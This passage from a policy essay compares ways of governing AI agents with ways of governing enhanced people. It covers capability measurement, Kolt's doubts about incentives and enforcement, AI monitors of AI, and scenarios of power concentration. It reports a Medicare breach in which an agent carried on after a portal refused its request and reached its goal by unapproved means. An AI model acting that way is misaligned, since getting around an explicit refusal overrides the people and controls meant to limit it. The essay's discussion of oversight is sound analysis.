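A regulator that wants stricter rules for more capable agents needs to know how capable an agent is. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a system's time horizon, which measures capability by the length of tasks the system can complete. A system with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

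METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that level by spring 2026. The tasks can show that such an agent has a long time horizon, but two agents with very different horizons could get the same result. If a law set stricter rules for agents with a time horizon above 40 hours, nobody could reliably tell which agents it covered.

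Evaluators could write longer tasks, so this isn't yet a radical gap. But timing three people on a single 200-hour task would take 600 hours of skilled work, and an estimate needs many tasks. By the time the evaluators finished, companies might have released better systems.

A time horizon also doesn't measure whether an agent respects limits. The Medicare agent caused trouble because it carried on after a refusal, and a test of how long a task it could finish would not have revealed that. Regulators would need to test conduct separately, ideally with obstacles that an obedient agent would not try to get around.

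### Remedies designed for people

Somebody still has to control artificial agents, even when companies are accountable for them. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that incentives, monitoring or enforcement, the usual ways of controlling a human agent, would be enough to control an artificial one.

Incentives work on people because people want things for themselves. A manager with shares in the company, for example, gains when the owners gain. An AI agent has no obvious use for money. Its designers might be able to make it care about its own wealth, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's reply that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. An agent that valued its own savings might overcharge its client.

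Kolt also thinks incentives often address the wrong problem. Human agents tend to do harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often do it through incompetence, as when a customer-service agent misstates a company's policy. The Medicare breach doesn't fit either description well. The agent was competent, and nothing suggests that it acted in its own interest. It seems to have pursued its assigned task by means nobody had approved.

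Another of Kolt's examples is closer to the Australian case. A user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't forbid fraud, because a human employee would know not to commit it. Developers can't list every forbidden method in advance, so they need agents that recognise unstated limits. In Australia, though, the limit was explicit, because the portal had refused the request.

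People use AI agents partly because they are faster than people, and much of that advantage disappears if a person has to check every step. Developers have therefore begun to monitor AI with AI. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day while its models helped it review about 50 petabytes of data for past misconduct. No parliamentary committee could do a review on that scale itself.

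Kolt warns that a monitoring system can fail in the same ways as the agents it watches, and that people may rely on it too much. If the monitor and the agents come from the same company and share much of their training, they might also have the same blind spots. A public body could test the monitor with planted violations, as the invented council could test its inspectors.

Kolt's forms of enforcement include ending the relationship, legal penalties and informal sanctions. A company can end the relationship by switching an agent off, if it finds all the copies and any other agents doing work the first one delegated. Legal penalties and informal sanctions have no obvious effect on existing agents. Kolt therefore proposes new legal and technical means of making agents' activity visible and deciding who is liable for it.

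His doubts are convincing about agents but less so about their developers. Executives care about money and their reputations, and most want to avoid prison. The Australian hearing seems to have changed how OpenAI reports breaches without any change to an agent's goals. Pressure on developers works only while they can control their agents. If they can't, a large penalty might still persuade them not to run those agents at all, which may be the safest result.

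### A good ruler or a system of checks

*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on Windows on Theory, argues that governments should not let an AI system take more decisions, even if developers solved these problems and made it both highly capable and reliably kind. Barak is responding partly to Amodei's suggestion that AI systems might one day distribute resources to people according to what the systems think it makes sense to reward. He thinks this would put the AI in the role of a parent and come close to benevolent dictatorship.

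Barak says the United States has lasted for 250 years because of checks and balances, not because all its presidents were saints or geniuses. He concludes that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a laboratory or the AI itself. He thinks a well-trained model's good character is no substitute for the democratic process. Barak works on AI safety and accepts that the risks are real, but he recalls that American officials pointed to real Soviet spies and terrorists to justify taking away people's freedoms.

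The historical argument is only partly reassuring. Those checks also let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, and they developed among people of roughly equal ability. Barak admits that more computing power makes systems more intelligent, which favours the few organisations that can afford it. He says people can choose to distribute this power more widely but doesn't explain how. Wider distribution would worry Persson and Savulescu, since some of the power would reach malicious people.

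The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes that American law require an identifiable person to review any life-altering decision by an AI system and record the reasons for approving or rejecting it. Citizens would then know whom to challenge. This would work well if the reviewer understood the decision, but a reviewer who couldn't follow the decisions, or had to approve hundreds a day, would mainly serve to take the blame for them.

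Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, fears that democratic checks could remain in law but stop working. In an interview with Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she imagines an America that still holds elections. Party insiders choose the candidates using biased AI systems that favour people who approve of what the big technology companies are doing. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the best handouts. A small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment.

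She argues that anyone who wants to run a huge company or stage a coup today needs many people to cooperate, and that those people can refuse. If AI systems could do nearly all human work, a small group with enough computers wouldn't need that cooperation, so citizens could still vote but could no longer exert pressure by striking.

Hadshar acknowledges that almost everyone would lose from this and so has a reason to prevent it. But she doubts that people would coordinate in time, especially if AI had also made it harder for them to understand what was happening. Past tyrannies fell partly because they had rivals, and she worries that a single dominant power would have none.

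Her scenario is an illustration, and she says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving. Events in Australia don't yet resemble her scenario. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government refused OpenAI and Anthropic exemptions from copyright law for model training, and that both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting. But the government also wants those companies to invest in the country, and Marles said of AI that "this is not a technology that we can run away from". A government will find it harder to penalise a company whose systems it badly needs.

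Hadshar also points out that oversight can move power without dispersing it. Government control of AI laboratories makes it harder for a laboratory to seize power, but easier for the government to do so. She wants several branches of government to have access to the best AI systems. This seems wise, because a parliament that depended on the executive for its analysis could hardly check the executive's power.

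### What does not carry over to enhanced people

Several methods that work on AI agents would be wrong or impossible to use on people. OpenAI can record everything an agent does in training and reread it months later. The invented council could put cameras in a laboratory that handled dangerous organisms, but it could not justify recording everything its 200 researchers said and did, because they have a right to privacy that no AI agent currently has.

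Developers can also test the same agent repeatedly. If an agent breaks the rules in one run out of 500, a thousand independent test runs would catch at least one violation about 86% of the time. An enhanced researcher can't go through the same week a thousand times, and she would remember the earlier tests. The council would have to judge her by one career, during which she might never face the temptation that mattered.

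If a test reveals a fault, the developer can retrain the agent or switch it off. The council should not do either to a researcher against her will, since retraining her in the same sense would mean altering her mind. This limit is worth keeping even though it makes enhanced people harder to correct than software.

Copying also makes AI agents harder to manage, because a company can turn one agent into a million, all with the same hidden fault. Two hundred people given the same enhancement would still differ in upbringing, friendships and conscience, so one of them might report a colleague who falsified a safety test. She could also explain her own conduct to the council and would have reason to fear its penalties, so Kolt's doubts about incentives apply much less to her.

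Holding the company responsible would also be hard to apply to enhanced people. A "failure to prevent" offence makes sense for OpenAI because it builds and runs its agents. If the same offence applied to a clinic that enhanced people, the clinic would be answerable for what adult patients chose to do years later. It might refuse to treat anyone, or demand the right to monitor its patients for life. The council could hold the clinic responsible for the safety of the treatment, and the laboratory for the conditions of the work, but the researcher would have to answer for her own decisions.
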